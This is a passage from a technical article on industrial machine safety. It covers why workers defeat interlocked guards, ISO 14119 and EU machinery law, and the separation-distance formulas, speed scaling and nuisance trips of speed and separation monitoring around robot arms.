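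The incentives differed greatly between activities, even behind the same guard. At the horticultural firm, an interlocked enclosure surrounded a conveyor. The practitioner listed 45 incentives to bypass it when clearing jams and rated the probability of bypassing as high, and people were already doing it. For weekly cleaning, the practitioner listed 22 incentives and rated the probability as moderate. People also bypassed a light curtain on a wrapping machine while they wrapped bags, but not while they cleaned the machine. These differences are the study's strongest support for ISO's approach of assessing tasks one by one.

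In 20 of the 37 activities, people were already bypassing a safeguard. The companies volunteered and selected their own machines, so this isn't an industry-wide rate. For 17 of the 20, the practitioners noted that people had to remove the safeguard to do the job because no suitable operating mode existed. These would count as high incentives in the German scheme, and a better lock would not have solved the problem.

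In the one robot cell in the sample, people bypassed the stop triggered by opening the enclosure so they could teach the robot its positions. The listed incentives included time, convenience, cost pressure and habit, but not a restricted view. That fits the earlier guess that the view matters less around robots, though it is only one cell.

The tool's "probability" levels don't predict what will happen at a new machine, because an activity can go above "moderate" to "significant" or "high" only if people already bypass the safeguard. A company could still use the levels to decide which machines to fix first, as Haghighi and colleagues propose.

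### The current edition and EU law

ISO published the third edition of the standard in September 2024. The main changes ISO lists concern hardware and testing, and none concerns the motive to defeat. They include test procedures for locks, guidance on faults in switches wired in series, and a new annex on trapped-key systems, in which the key that opens the door comes free only when the machine is off. The clause headed "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat" has about two pages on system design and the procedure and about five on measures that make defeat harder. An annex on the motive is informative, so designers don't have to use its method.

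CEN adopted the text unchanged as EN ISO 14119:2025. An amendment followed in June 2026, and BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the British edition, contains the amended text and an annex that matches the clauses with requirements of the Machinery Directive. The annex matches the clause on the motive to defeat with the requirements on safety integration, interlocked movable guards and maintenance. The European version of the previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2013), listed only the requirement on interlocked guards for that clause.

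The Directive's most direct rule on defeat, section 1.4.1 of Annex I, requires that guards and protective devices not be easy to bypass or put out of action. The section also addresses part of the motive for defeat by requiring that they obstruct the view of the process as little as possible and, where possible, allow essential work such as changing tools without anyone removing or disabling them. But the 2026 annex does not include section 1.4.1 among its requirements, so a manufacturer who follows ISO 14119 gets no formal presumption of having met it.

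Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January). It keeps the rule that safeguards must not be easy to bypass and adds provisions on matters such as machine learning in safety functions. The 2026 annex still refers to the Directive, and ISO 14119 will also need to be cited under the Regulation.

### Where the method runs out

ISO 14119 covers interlocks on guards, so in the palletizing cell it applies to the interlocked door on one side but not to the laser scanner on another. Somebody who finds the scanner annoying can bypass it without a spare tongue, by redrawing the protective field in software if they have the password or by asking the integrator to do it. A speed limit in the safety layer can be changed the same way. If the limit keeps stopping the arm because the planner commands fast motions, an engineer under pressure has a reason to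 raise it, and no row of the table covers that.

The law is broader, since section 1.4.1 applies to protective devices as well as guards, and designers must consider foreseeable misuse in any case. The rating method would also work for a scanner or a software limit, because the question of what someone gains by defeating it is the same. The 2020 trial included light curtains without difficulty. But designers don't have to use the table for these safeguards.

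The rating also depends on who gives it. In the 2020 trial, the practitioner at the horticultural firm listed at least 29 incentives for every safeguard that people bypassed, while the one at the paper firm listed only two for six of its eight activities. The machines differed, but it is hard to believe they differed that much, and some of the gap probably reflects how thoroughly each person went through the list. Haghighi and colleagues recommend a team that includes operators, because safety practitioners don't run the machines. The operator's view is harder to get at the design stage, before the machine exists, but robot integrators usually build a cell for a known customer and can ask the people who will work in it.

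The scheme assumes that the probability of defeat is directly proportional to the benefit, but there is little evidence for this. DGUV attributes the assumption to the 2006 study, but the detailed part of that study had no comparison group, so it can't show how often people leave a safeguard alone when they would gain just as much by defeating it.

According to the institute, the table alone can't show whether anyone will act on an incentive in a particular case, because that also depends on how much the safeguard bothers the person and whether the company tolerates defeat. In its later survey, DGUV found a statistically significant link between management's tolerance and the frequency of both defeat and the resulting accidents. Designers have no influence over that tolerance.

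## Speed and separation monitoring and the distance it must keep

The scanner's protective field on the open side of the palletizing cell has to be deep enough for the arm to stop before a person reaches it. If the integrator sizes the field for the arm's top speed, it is large and people keep stepping into it. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) ties the required distance to the arm's actual speed. The arm has to slow down as a person approaches, and it has to stop only when even its lowest speed would be too fast. The amount of production lost depends on the short sum that gives the required distance and on the values the integrator puts into it.

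### What the distance consists of

The protective separation distance is the smallest permitted gap between a person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot. The formula for it appeared in ISO/TS 15066 in 2016. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, set it out as a sum of six terms:

- the distance the person can walk towards the robot while the system reacts and the arm brakes
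- the distance the arm travels during the reaction time, before it begins to slow down
- the arm's braking distance
- an intrusion allowance, for how far a hand or foot can get past the sensor before it reacts
- the uncertainty in the person's measured position
- the uncertainty in the robot's own position, which is usually tiny

Svarny and colleagues calculated the required separation distance for a light KUKA arm with a top speed of 1 metre per second. The arm took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to brake. In that time a person could walk 0.85 metres, while the arm travelled 0.1 metres before braking and 0.22 metres while braking. The total was 1.17 metres, and the person's walking accounted for nearly three quarters of it.

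The formula applies to everyone in the workspace and every moving part of the robot, so the arm's elbow sets the distance whenever it is nearer to someone than the gripper is. An integrator can calculate the distance once, for the worst moment of the cycle, or have the system recalculate it continuously from the current speeds.

ISO (2025) gives SSM its own clause in Part 2 of ISO 10218, and the binding annex on separation distance is four pages long.

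### Why 1.6 metres per second

According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, a system that doesn't measure how fast people move has to assume they move at 1.6 metres per second. This is a brisk walk of nearly 6 kilometres an hour.

ISO 13855 uses the same walking speed. Its third edition (ISO, 2024) describes the values for walking and arm movements as "time tested and proven in practical experience". The standard applies to people aged 14 and over. It doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, and a note adds that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower. The 2010 edition used the same words about practical experience, according to CSA Group's catalogue entry, *ISO 13855:2010*.

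The new edition also has rules for "dynamic" separation distances, which change as the machine moves, and defines a safety function called speed and separation control, which is close to SSM. The edition came out on 21 November 2024, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025). Part 2 of ISO 10218, published about three months later, still cites the 2010 edition by its date, so the newer rules don't automatically apply to robot cells. The 2024 edition also calls the intrusion allowance a "reaching distance", so integrators may see both names.

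### From a distance to a speed limit

The sum is easy to solve if we assume the arm brakes at a constant rate and combine the last three terms into a single allowance, C. Let v be the arm's speed towards the person, a its deceleration, v_h the person's speed towards the arm, and T the reaction time.

The arm needs v/a seconds to brake, so the person can walk for T + v/a seconds and covers v_h(T + v/a). The arm travels vT before braking starts. Its average speed during braking is v/2, so it travels another v²/(2a). The distance is therefore

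d = v_h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C

A system that measures the distance needs the formula the other way round, to find the highest speed it can allow. Multiplying by 2a and collecting the terms gives a quadratic equation in v:

v² + 2(aT + v_h)v + 2a(v_hT + C − d) = 0

Its larger root is the speed limit:

v = √(v_h² + a²T² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the same limit. If the result is zero or negative, the arm must stand still.

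If a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot has a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a distance allowance of 0.2 metres, the arm must be still by the time the person is 0.52 metres away. It may move at 0.8 metres per second when the person is 1.0 metre away, and at about 2.0 metres per second when they are 2.0 metres away. The table breaks down the distance needed at each speed, in metres.

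| Arm speed (m/s) | Person walks during reaction | Person walks during braking | Arm moves during reaction | Arm brakes | Allowance | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.96 |

The person's walking accounts for the largest share of the distance in every row, from 58% when the arm moves at 0.8 metres per second to 49% at 2.0. The arm's travel adds more than walking does only above about 2.5 metres per second.

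Halving the reaction time to 0.1 seconds would let the arm keep moving until the person is 0.36 metres away, instead of 0.52. The speed limit would rise from 0.8 to about 1.2 metres per second at a distance of 1.0 metre, and from about 2.0 to 2.5 at 2.0 metres. Doubling the braking strength instead would raise the limit slightly less at 1.0 metre, to 1.15, but more at 2.0 metres, to 2.9. It wouldn't change the 0.52 metres, because a stationary arm has nothing to brake. A faster reaction therefore helps more when people work close to the robot. One way to achieve it is to have the scanner react after fewer sweeps, but stray readings from dust will then stop the robot more often.

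### Load and reach

The deceleration varies with the arm's load and reach because a joint can brake with only a limited torque. If a mass m moves at speed v at a distance r from the joint, and the brake applies a torque τ, the mass travels mv²r/(2τ) before it stops. In this simple case, doubling the load doubles the braking distance, and so does doubling the reach at the same speed. If the joint turns at the same rate with twice the reach, the load moves twice as fast and the braking distance grows eightfold. In practice, doubling the load less than doubles the distance because the brakes must also stop the arm's own mass. Gravity can help or hinder the brakes.

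If a heavy box and a stretched arm halve the deceleration in the example to 2.5 metres per second squared, the distance needed at 2.0 metres per second grows from 1.96 to 3.0 metres. With a person 1.0 metre away, the speed limit falls from 0.8 to 0.5 metres per second.

The base joint, which swings the whole arm, has the longest braking distance at high speed, so Kumar, Arora and Sahin tested their sensors while the robot swung 180 degrees about its base (*Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays*, 2019).

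An integrator can use the worst-case deceleration for every movement, which is simple but slows the arm even when its gripper is empty. Alternatively, the safety layer can choose a value for the current load and posture, but then safety depends on the load setting being correct. If the setting is 5 kilograms and the gripper holds 20, the calculated braking distance will be too short.

### What the sensor can see

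Joe Falco, an engineer at the US standards institute NIST, explains in Tech Briefs' *How Do Collaborative Robots Spot Human Operators?* that the integrator chooses the sensor. NIST's demonstration used laser scanners at ankle height. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier system in which scanners measured the position and speed of anything moving near the robot. The system then calculated the safe distance and stopped or restarted the robot.

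The NIST group also had to deal with occlusion, where one object hides another from the sensor. Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012) combined several line scanners to track people and added a check for places the scanners couldn't see (*Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*).

A scanner at ankle height detects legs but not arms, so a person leaning forward can have a hand much nearer the robot than the scanner measures. The allowance has to cover this difference. With an allowance of 0.85 metres, roughly the length of an outstretched arm, the robot in the example would have to stand still when the person's legs were 1.17 metres away. With the legs 2.0 metres away, its speed limit would be 1.3 metres per second instead of 2.0. An allowance of 0.2 metres is realistic only for a sensor that detects hands.

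Svarny and colleagues used a depth camera with OpenPose, software that finds body points such as the nose and wrists in an image, to measure a person's distance from the nearest moving part of the robot's arm. When they measured from the robot's base instead, as a simple zone system does, they had to add the arm's full reach of 0.8 metres, which raised the stopping distance from 1.17 to 1.97 metres. The camera method needed a smaller addition, to allow for the thickness of the wrist, which brought the distance between wrist and gripper to 1.33 metres.

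But neither the camera nor the software was safety-rated. The researchers also discarded any body point that OpenPose reported with a confidence below 0.6, since many of these were false. This avoids nuisance trips, but OpenPose may also report low confidence for a person half hidden behind a pallet, and the robot would then treat the space as empty. A safety-rated scanner, by contrast, stops the robot when it fails. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes rules for positioning stereo cameras and laser devices that scan in three dimensions.

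Kumar and colleagues put the sensors on the robot itself, in three rings of eight small laser rangefinders around the arm. Each sensor covers a cone of 25 degrees, so the eight in a ring together span 200 of the 360 degrees around the arm. They work best up to 1.31 metres and deliver 30 to 50 readings a second. In the worked example, the arm can move at about 1.2 metres per second at most when a person is 1.31 metres away. A faster arm would need to detect people from further away than these sensors reliably can.

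According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), robots can keep working with a person only about 0.2 metres away if the system continuously measures the person's pose and calculates everywhere the person and robot could move. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.2 metres in an eighth of a second, so sensing, reaction and braking would all have to happen within that time.

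### One formula, several distances

Engineers who follow the same specification can calculate quite different separation distances. The table shows the distance under several interpretations for the worked example, with the arm moving at 2.0 metres per second.

| Reading | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| The formula as derived above | 1.96 m |
| The arm's full speed counted throughout braking | 2.36 m |
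| Half of the reaction time left out | 1.60 m |
| A measured walking speed of 0.5 m/s used in place of 1.6 | 1.30 m |
| The person's speed ignored | 1.00 m |

Svarny and colleagues interpreted the specification as multiplying the arm's top speed by the full braking time. They used half the top speed instead, and called this a slight alteration of a very conservative rule. Half is correct if the arm slows at a constant rate. Using the full speed would have increased their separation distance from 1.17 to 1.38 metres.

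The reaction time is easier to get wrong. The 2022 planning paper defines it as the robot's reaction time, *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) defines it as the system's, and Kumar and colleagues define it as that of the robot and sensor together. Svarny and colleagues use 0.1 seconds, the time their arm took to respond to a stop signal. This seems to leave out the time the camera and software needed before they sent the signal. Each extra tenth of a second would add 0.26 metres to the required distance at that arm's top speed.

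The survey of sensors gives a surprisingly short example distance of 0.236 metres for an arm moving at 5 metres per second. The survey notes that this figure leaves out the allowances for the sensor. The figure also assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and travels only 5 centimetres before stopping. Under steady braking, the arm would travel 25 centimetres in that time, bringing the total to about 0.44 metres.

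There is also disagreement over whether to count the person's speed, the robot's, or both. Kumar and colleagues built three versions of their system: one used the relative speed of person and robot, one used only the robot's speed, and one used fixed distances that ignored both speeds. The second version ignores the person's speed, so it is safe only if the person doesn't approach.

Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021), in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, read the specification as limiting only the arm's speed towards the person. In their experiment, the arm slowed down as it approached the person and sped up as it moved away. This reading seems reasonable, but it can make the short formula above give too short a distance. If an arm sweeps past a person at 2.0 metres per second, its speed towards them is zero, and the formula gives only 0.52 metres. The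 arm still needs 0.4 seconds to brake, and the person can walk into it during that time. Counting the full braking time gives 1.16 metres. Pupa and colleagues avoid this error by keeping the stopping time as a separate quantity. But they applied the limit only to the tip of the robot arm and tracked only the person's right arm, and they warn that considering a single direction for each part of the robot can be unreliable.

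Another dispute about ISO/TS 15066 concerns contact rather than distance. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the standard's definitions leave unclear which force limit applies when a robot clamps a hand only briefly. They tested different interpretations on four commercial robots.

### Assuming that people walk towards the robot

Critics of SSM object that it assumes the worst case even when people stand still or walk away. Pupa and colleagues call the usual practice overly conservative. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, say that its conservative assumptions cause unnecessary halts. In the example, the arm may move at 0.8 metres per second when somebody is standing 1.0 metre away, but it could move at 2.0 metres per second if the formula took the person's speed as zero.

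A worker at a bench 1.0 metre from the arm would keep it slow for the whole shift, which gives people a reason to bypass the safeguard. They could do so by changing the person's assumed speed in the software. Lowering it from 1.6 to 0.8 metres per second would raise the arm's speed limit to 1.3 metres per second, and nobody looking at the cell would see any difference.

The system can guarantee separation only by assuming that a person standing still may start walking towards the arm. The sensor shows where the person is now, but the arm needs time to react and brake. Suppose the system lets the arm move at 2.0 metres per second because the person is standing still 1.0 metre away, and the person then walks towards it. The arm takes 0.6 seconds to stop and travels 0.8 metres in that time. Even if the person takes half a second to reach walking speed, they cover 0.56 metres before the arm stops.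 The combined distance is 1.36 metres, which is more than the gap between them, so they collide.

The objection is stronger for people who are walking away, since nobody can turn round and move far in 0.6 seconds. The specification lets a system use a measured speed instead of 1.6 metres per second, which recovers part of the lost time. But the guarantee then also depends on a safety-rated speed measurement and on the person not speeding up before the arm has stopped. Parma and colleagues include the person's acceleration in the calculation, which is a step towards forecasting people's movements.

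A person can also approach faster than 1.6 metres per second. If someone 1.0 metre away runs at 3 metres per second towards an arm moving at 0.8 metres per second, they meet after about 0.27 seconds, while the arm is still moving at nearly 0.5 metres per second. An integrator could cover running by putting 3 metres per second into the formula, which would limit the arm to 0.24 metres per second when a person is 1.0 metre away.

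## Slowing down by degrees instead of stopping

The separation formula gives the highest permitted speed for every distance between the arm and a person. An integrator can apply it by stopping the arm when somebody crosses a fixed line, or by slowing the arm as they come nearer. Both designs protect people if the arm never exceeds the limit, but they differ in how much work the arm gets done while somebody is nearby.

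### Four responses to the same worker

Suppose a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second towards the arm from the previous example. The arm reacts in 0.2 seconds, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and normally moves at 2.0 metres per second. The table gives the arm's highest speed, in metres per second, if the worker stops at the distance on the left. The arm moves towards the worker in every column except the last.

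| Distance to worker | Stop at a fixed line | Three zones | Continuous scaling | Continuous scaling, arm moving sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.2 m | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 m | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 m | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 m | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest design stops the arm when the worker crosses a line 1.96 metres away, the distance needed when the arm moves at full speed. This always satisfies the separation inequality, which requires the gap between worker and arm to be at least the distance needed. Until the worker reaches the line, the gap is larger than necessary, and after that the arm is already stopping within the distance the line allows for. But the arm does no work while the worker stands 1.5 metres away.

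With three zones, the arm slows to 0.8 metres per second when a worker enters the warning field and stops when the worker is 1.00 metre away, which is enough distance at that speed. If an integrator puts the outer edge of the warning field at 1.96 metres, the inequality fails for a moment, because the worker and the arm together close 0.72 metres during the reaction time and the arm is still at full speed when the gap is only 1.24 metres. If the worker keeps walking, the arm comes to rest 0.13 metres away, having used up part of the 0.20-metre allowance for measurement errors and reaching hands. Moving the edge out to 2.68 metres makes the inequality hold throughout, but the arm then slows for a worker standing 2.2 metres away, whereas with the single line it would have stayed at full speed.

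Svarny and colleagues made this correction for their light arm by adding together 0.73 metres for slowing from full to reduced speed and 0.60 metres for stopping from there. The arm therefore began to slow when the person was 1.33 metres away, whereas a direct stop would have had to begin at 1.17 metres. Although it slowed earlier, the arm kept working until the person was 0.60 metres away.

Continuous scaling lowers the speed smoothly along the limit. As the worker approaches, the limit falls by 3 to 4 metres per second every second, and the arm can brake faster than that. But the arm reacts 0.2 seconds late, so if it runs exactly at its limit, it breaks the inequality as soon as the worker takes another step, and the safety layer has to stop it. To avoid this, the integrator has to hold the speed somewhat below the limit or start slowing the arm earlier, as with the warning field.

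The scaling law can be simpler than the formula. In the factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the speed rises in a straight line from zero at the protective field to normal speed at the edge of the warning field. In the example, a straight line from 0.52 to 1.96 metres stays below the exact limit between those distances, so the inequality still holds. The arm's speed limit is a little lower as a result, at 0.94 metres per second instead of 1.08 when the worker is 1.2 metres away. Bajrami and colleagues value the straight line because a safety assessor can follow it during acceptance testing.

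The last column counts only the motion that shortens the gap. An arm sweeping sideways at 2.0 metres per second needs a gap of only 1.16 metres, as calculated earlier, instead of 1.96. With the worker 1.2 metres away, an arm on a path that runs half towards the worker and half sideways would keep about 70% of its normal pace. It would keep 54% if the system ignored direction and 40% with three zones, and it would stop with the single line.

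An arm turning about its base moves in an arc, so its direction can change during a stop. Scalera, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration*, therefore calculated the arm's speed towards the person over the whole planned stop, assuming that the person kept walking towards the arm. They also used the arm's real braking ability, with software that looked at each moment for the quickest stop the motors could achieve in the arm's current posture. If the arm in the example could brake twice as hard because it was folded and empty, its limit at 1.2 metres would rise from 1.1 to about 1.6 metres per second. The inequality then holds only if the model of the arm's mass and motors is correct.

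### The same path on a slower timetable

Most scaling methods separate the arm's path, which is the series of positions it passes through, from the timing, which sets when it reaches each one. The scaling software multiplies the speed along the path by a factor between 0 and 1. All joints slow in the same proportion, so the tool goes through the same points later than planned. Pupa and colleagues insist on keeping to the path because an arm that leaves the path its planner checked could hit something else.

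Zanchettin, Ceriani and colleagues (2015), in *Safety in human-robot collaborative manufacturing environments*, found the factor by solving a small optimization problem every 4 milliseconds. The software looked for the largest factor at which every part of the arm could still stop before reaching the person. A solution always exists, because a factor of zero stops the arm and satisfies every constraint. The calculation took a quarter of a millisecond on average and at most 0.37 milliseconds. When several people are near, the paper's text takes the largest of the individual limits, which must be an error, since only the smallest satisfies all of them.

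The arm had seven joints, one more than it needed to place a tool at a given point and angle, so it could move its elbow without moving the tool. As soon as a person entered the working area, the arm drew its elbow in as a precaution and kept working at full speed. It slowed down only when the person came closer.

A path-preserving method gets stuck if the person stays in the way, so Pupa and colleagues let the software request a new path whenever the factor fell to 0.2 or below. When a person came very close, the arm stood still for about 1.5 seconds while the planner worked, then finished its movement on the new path. When Pupa and colleagues repeated the experiment without these requests, the arm stopped and waited until the person left. Changing the path is fine for an arm carrying a box through open space, but not for one that has to follow a particular line on a workpiece.

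Slowing also fails when the result of the work depends on the arm's speed. Suppose a nozzle lays glue at 4 millilitres per second while the arm moves at 0.2 metres per second, which gives 20 millilitres per metre. If the arm slows to 0.05 metres per second for a passer-by, the bead gets four times as much glue per metre. A pump that matches its flow to the arm's actual speed can correct this until it reaches its lowest steady flow, but a full stop may still leave a blob or a gap. An arm that picks parts off a moving conveyor has a similar problem, because the conveyor doesn't slow down with it.

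In arc welding, halving the torch speed doubles the heat that goes into each centimetre of metal, which can burn through thin sheet. But a torch often moves at only about a centimetre per second, and in the example the separation limit allows that speed until the person is within a few millimetres of the distance at which the arm must stop. Stops therefore disrupt welding much more than gradual slowing does, and scaling helps mainly with the fast moves between seams.

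### How much time it saves

Bajrami and colleagues measured a 9% productivity gain in working factory cells. The gain came from resizing the protective field, not from a new scaling law. Laboratory studies report much larger savings.

The best-known figures come from Scalera and colleagues' 2022 study, which compared three ways of deciding how large a zone to keep clear around a light Franka arm. The first calculated the quickest possible stop at each moment, the second chose the shortest workable stop from ten preset times, and the third used fixed zones sized for the worst case. All three left the arm at its programmed speed until a person came too close and then stopped it, so the study tests the benefit of using the arm's real braking ability, not of slowing it gradually.

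The researchers ran 100 simulations of each method, in which a person walked a rectangle around the arm at up to 1.6 metres per second and repeatedly entered its workspace. The task would have taken 10 seconds uninterrupted. They then tried each method once on the real arm, with a person walking around it and a task that would have taken 30 seconds uninterrupted.

| Method | Mean task time, simulated | Share of time standing still | Stops per run, simulated | Task time, one laboratory run |
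|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest possible stop | 12.05 s | 8.0% | 5.9 | 37.80 s |
| Best of ten preset times | 13.08 s | 8.7% | 10.0 | 51.45 s |
| Fixed zones | 29.21 s | 60.6% | 3 | 96.31 s |

In the laboratory run, the method took 26.5% less time than the comparable dynamic method and 60.8% less than fixed zones, and these are the figures that others quote. In the simulations, it saved about as much time against fixed zones (59%) but only 8% against the comparable method.

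In a follow-up, *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (Scalera, Lozer and colleagues, 2024), 27 volunteers walked along assigned paths into the workspace of the real arm. Compared with fixed zones, the quickest-stop method cut the task time by 60.7% and the preset times cut it by 53.0%, which implies that the first method took about 16% less time than the second. This is a better estimate than the 26.5% from a single run.

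The fixed zones were a weak baseline. They assumed that every stop took 0.40 seconds, while the calculated stops in the simulations averaged 0.10 seconds. Each fixed zone also had a radius of 1.58 metres around an arm that reaches only 0.86 metres, so the arm could move only when the simulated person was on the far side of the rectangle. The simulated reaction time was 5 milliseconds. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, as in the worked example, the person's walking alone would add 0.31 metres to each zone, roughly doubling the zones of the quickest-stop method.

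The dynamic methods also stopped the arm more often than the fixed zones did, though for much less time, and frequent interruptions give people more reason to bypass a safeguard.

Zanchettin and colleagues demonstrated continuous speed scaling on a two-armed ABB prototype, using a depth camera to track the person. They argue that it beats an earlier design that allowed only a stop, half speed or full speed, and they report better uptime but give no percentage. Byner, Matthias and Ding brought the idea closer to industrial use in 2019. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues report in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting* that this implementation used safety-rated distance sensors, and Scalera and colleagues add in a 2024 paper that it adjusted the speed to the arm's direction as well as the distance.

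### Creeping instead of stopping

Continuous scaling still stops the arm when a person gets too close. In the example, the arm stands still whenever the worker is within 0.52 metres, so scaling helps little when the two share a bench. Lucci and colleagues recommend SSM for people who enter the workspace only occasionally, and power and force limiting (PFL) for those who spend a lot of time there. Combining the two lets the arm keep moving by slowing to a speed at which a collision wouldn't injure anyone.

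Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, set out the formula for that speed:

v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the largest permitted force on a body part, k is the part's stiffness, and μ combines the mass of the body part with the effective mass of the arm. Stiffer body parts and heavier arms both lower the permitted speed. If the arm clamps the body part against something, the body part can't move away, so μ becomes the full effective mass of the arm. The standard's simple estimate of that mass is the load plus half the mass of the arm's moving parts.

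The table applies the formula to a light arm with an effective mass of 14 kilograms, the value in Lucci and colleagues' example, and to a large palletizing robot with 600 kilograms of moving parts and a 100-kilogram load. It uses the same force limits throughout, although the standard allows more force for brief contact without clamping.

| Body part | Force limit | Light arm, part free to move | Light arm, part clamped | Palletizing robot, part clamped |
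|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 0.67 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
| Upper arm | 150 N | 0.55 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 0.27 m/s | 0.24 m/s | 0.04 m/s |

A light arm can do useful work at these speeds, but the palletizing robot would hardly move. Lucci and colleagues acknowledge that gripping a sharp or heavy object can also rule out contact altogether.

Their combined rule allows the robot arm a speed of d/T plus the contact speed from the formula, where d is the distance to the person and T is the stopping time. If the stopping time is 0.5 seconds and contact would clamp the person's upper arm, a light robot arm 0.25 metres away may move at 0.73 metres per second, compared with 0.5 under SSM alone and 0.23 under PFL alone. As the distance falls to zero, so does d/T, and the robot touches the person at no more than 0.23 metres per second.

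This version assumes that the person is still or moving slowly. The contact formula limits the relative speed of arm and person, so a person who walks into a slow-moving arm at 1.6 metres per second makes contact at about eight times the limit. Lucci and colleagues say that their method could account for the person's motion, and they plan to add this.

They tested the rule on a small two-armed ABB robot, with a person and the robot making repetitive movements in a shared space. The robot already met the contact limits at full speed, so they cut the limits to a tenth to make the rule affect its speed. Counting only movements towards the person, the arm's average speed was 20% higher than with SSM alone and 460% higher than with PFL alone. The second figure is a poor guide to an ordinary cell, because cutting the force limits tenfold also cuts the PFL speed tenfold.

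The study's main measure was the arm's approach speed divided by its distance from the person, which averaged 1.18 per second with the combined rule, 0.64 with SSM and 0.45 with PFL. Lucci and colleagues treat a higher value as better productivity, but it also means less time to react. At the combined rule's average, the arm would reach the person in about 0.85 seconds if neither changed speed, compared with about 1.6 seconds at the SSM average.

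Svarny and colleagues applied the combination in steps. Their arm slowed to 0.42 metres per second when a person approached and stopped only if the person's head came within 0.60 metres, because they read the specification as forbidding any contact between a moving arm and the head. In a mock task repeated 20 times under each design, this was faster than every other design that protected the person. The reduced speed was based on a calculated limit of 0.50 metres per second for the chest, which assumed an empty gripper and a contact area of at least one square centimetre. A 7-kilogram load would lower the limit to 0.42, and contact with a corner of half that area would halve it.

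Under SSM, a moving arm should never touch anyone. The combined designs are meant only to keep any contact below the force and pressure limits, and whether they succeed depends on the tool's shape, the load and the body part it hits.

### What gradual slowing costs

To check a stop line, an engineer can measure the arm's stopping distance at top speed with the heaviest load and the longest reach. Continuous speed scaling has no single worst case to measure, because the limit changes with speed, posture, direction and distance. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a test protocol from a European robot safety project, uses a high-speed camera to check whether the control system prevents collisions in a systematic selection of hazardous situations. This can show that the system works in those situations, but the engineer still needs a reason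 to expect it to work in the untested ones between them.

The scaling software also needs a safe fallback for when it fails. Scalera and colleagues' program uses the worst-case stopping time if it can't find a solution in time. This is safe, but it suddenly enlarges the zone and may stop the arm for no reason the worker can see. Several of these laboratory systems also relied on cameras without a safety rating. Zanchettin and colleagues justified theirs with a risk assessment and the gentle design of their arm, which protected the person if the camera failed.

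Workers may also find it hard to tell why the arm's speed is changing. Under a direction-aware law, the arm speeds up when it turns away from a worker and slows when it swings back, even if nobody has moved. A fast arm could mean that the system has classified the movement as harmless or that it has failed to detect the worker. A painted line can mark the edge of a fixed field, but not of one that changes with the arm's speed. *SAPARO*, an experiment in the European robotics programme ECHORD, instead projected the moving boundaries onto a pressure-sensitive floor that located the worker.

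People may also learn to stand closer. Workers have less reason to keep back from an arm that slows a little than from one that halts as soon as they step over the line. None of these experiments tested this, and the volunteers in the 2024 study couldn't choose where to walk. If people do come closer, the separation inequality still protects them while the equipment works, and production slows somewhat. But they rely on that equipment for longer. Someone who works beside the arm for an eight-hour shift instead of entering for five minutes spends 96 times as long within its reach, so a dangerous failure of the sensor or controller has 96 times as much opportunity to injure them.

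## Unnecessary stops and false alarms

An arm that slows gradually still reacts to anyone nearby, including people just walking past. Its sensors can also react when nobody is there. Operators see these unnecessary stops as meaningless and may start to ignore the safeguard.

### Sensor errors, passers-by and real danger

A protective stop can have three causes. Sometimes the sensor is wrong, for example when a scanner registers dust or a reflection from shiny pallet wrap as a leg. Sometimes the sensor is right, but the person is only cutting across a corner of the field on the way to the next aisle. And sometimes a person is walking towards the moving arm and would have reached it if it hadn't stopped. The first two kinds of stop are nuisance trips, and only the third protects anyone.

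*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* makes a similar distinction for the alarms that industrial operators monitor. False alarms signal an emergency that doesn't exist, while nuisance alarms annoy people because they don't account for the situation.

A better sensor can prevent only the unnecessary stops caused by sensor errors. A scanner can't distinguish passers-by from people in danger, because both cross the edge of the field in the same way and differ only in what they do next. The arm in the earlier example takes 0.6 seconds to stop from 2.0 metres per second, so the safety layer has to trigger the stop before the person's next move is known.

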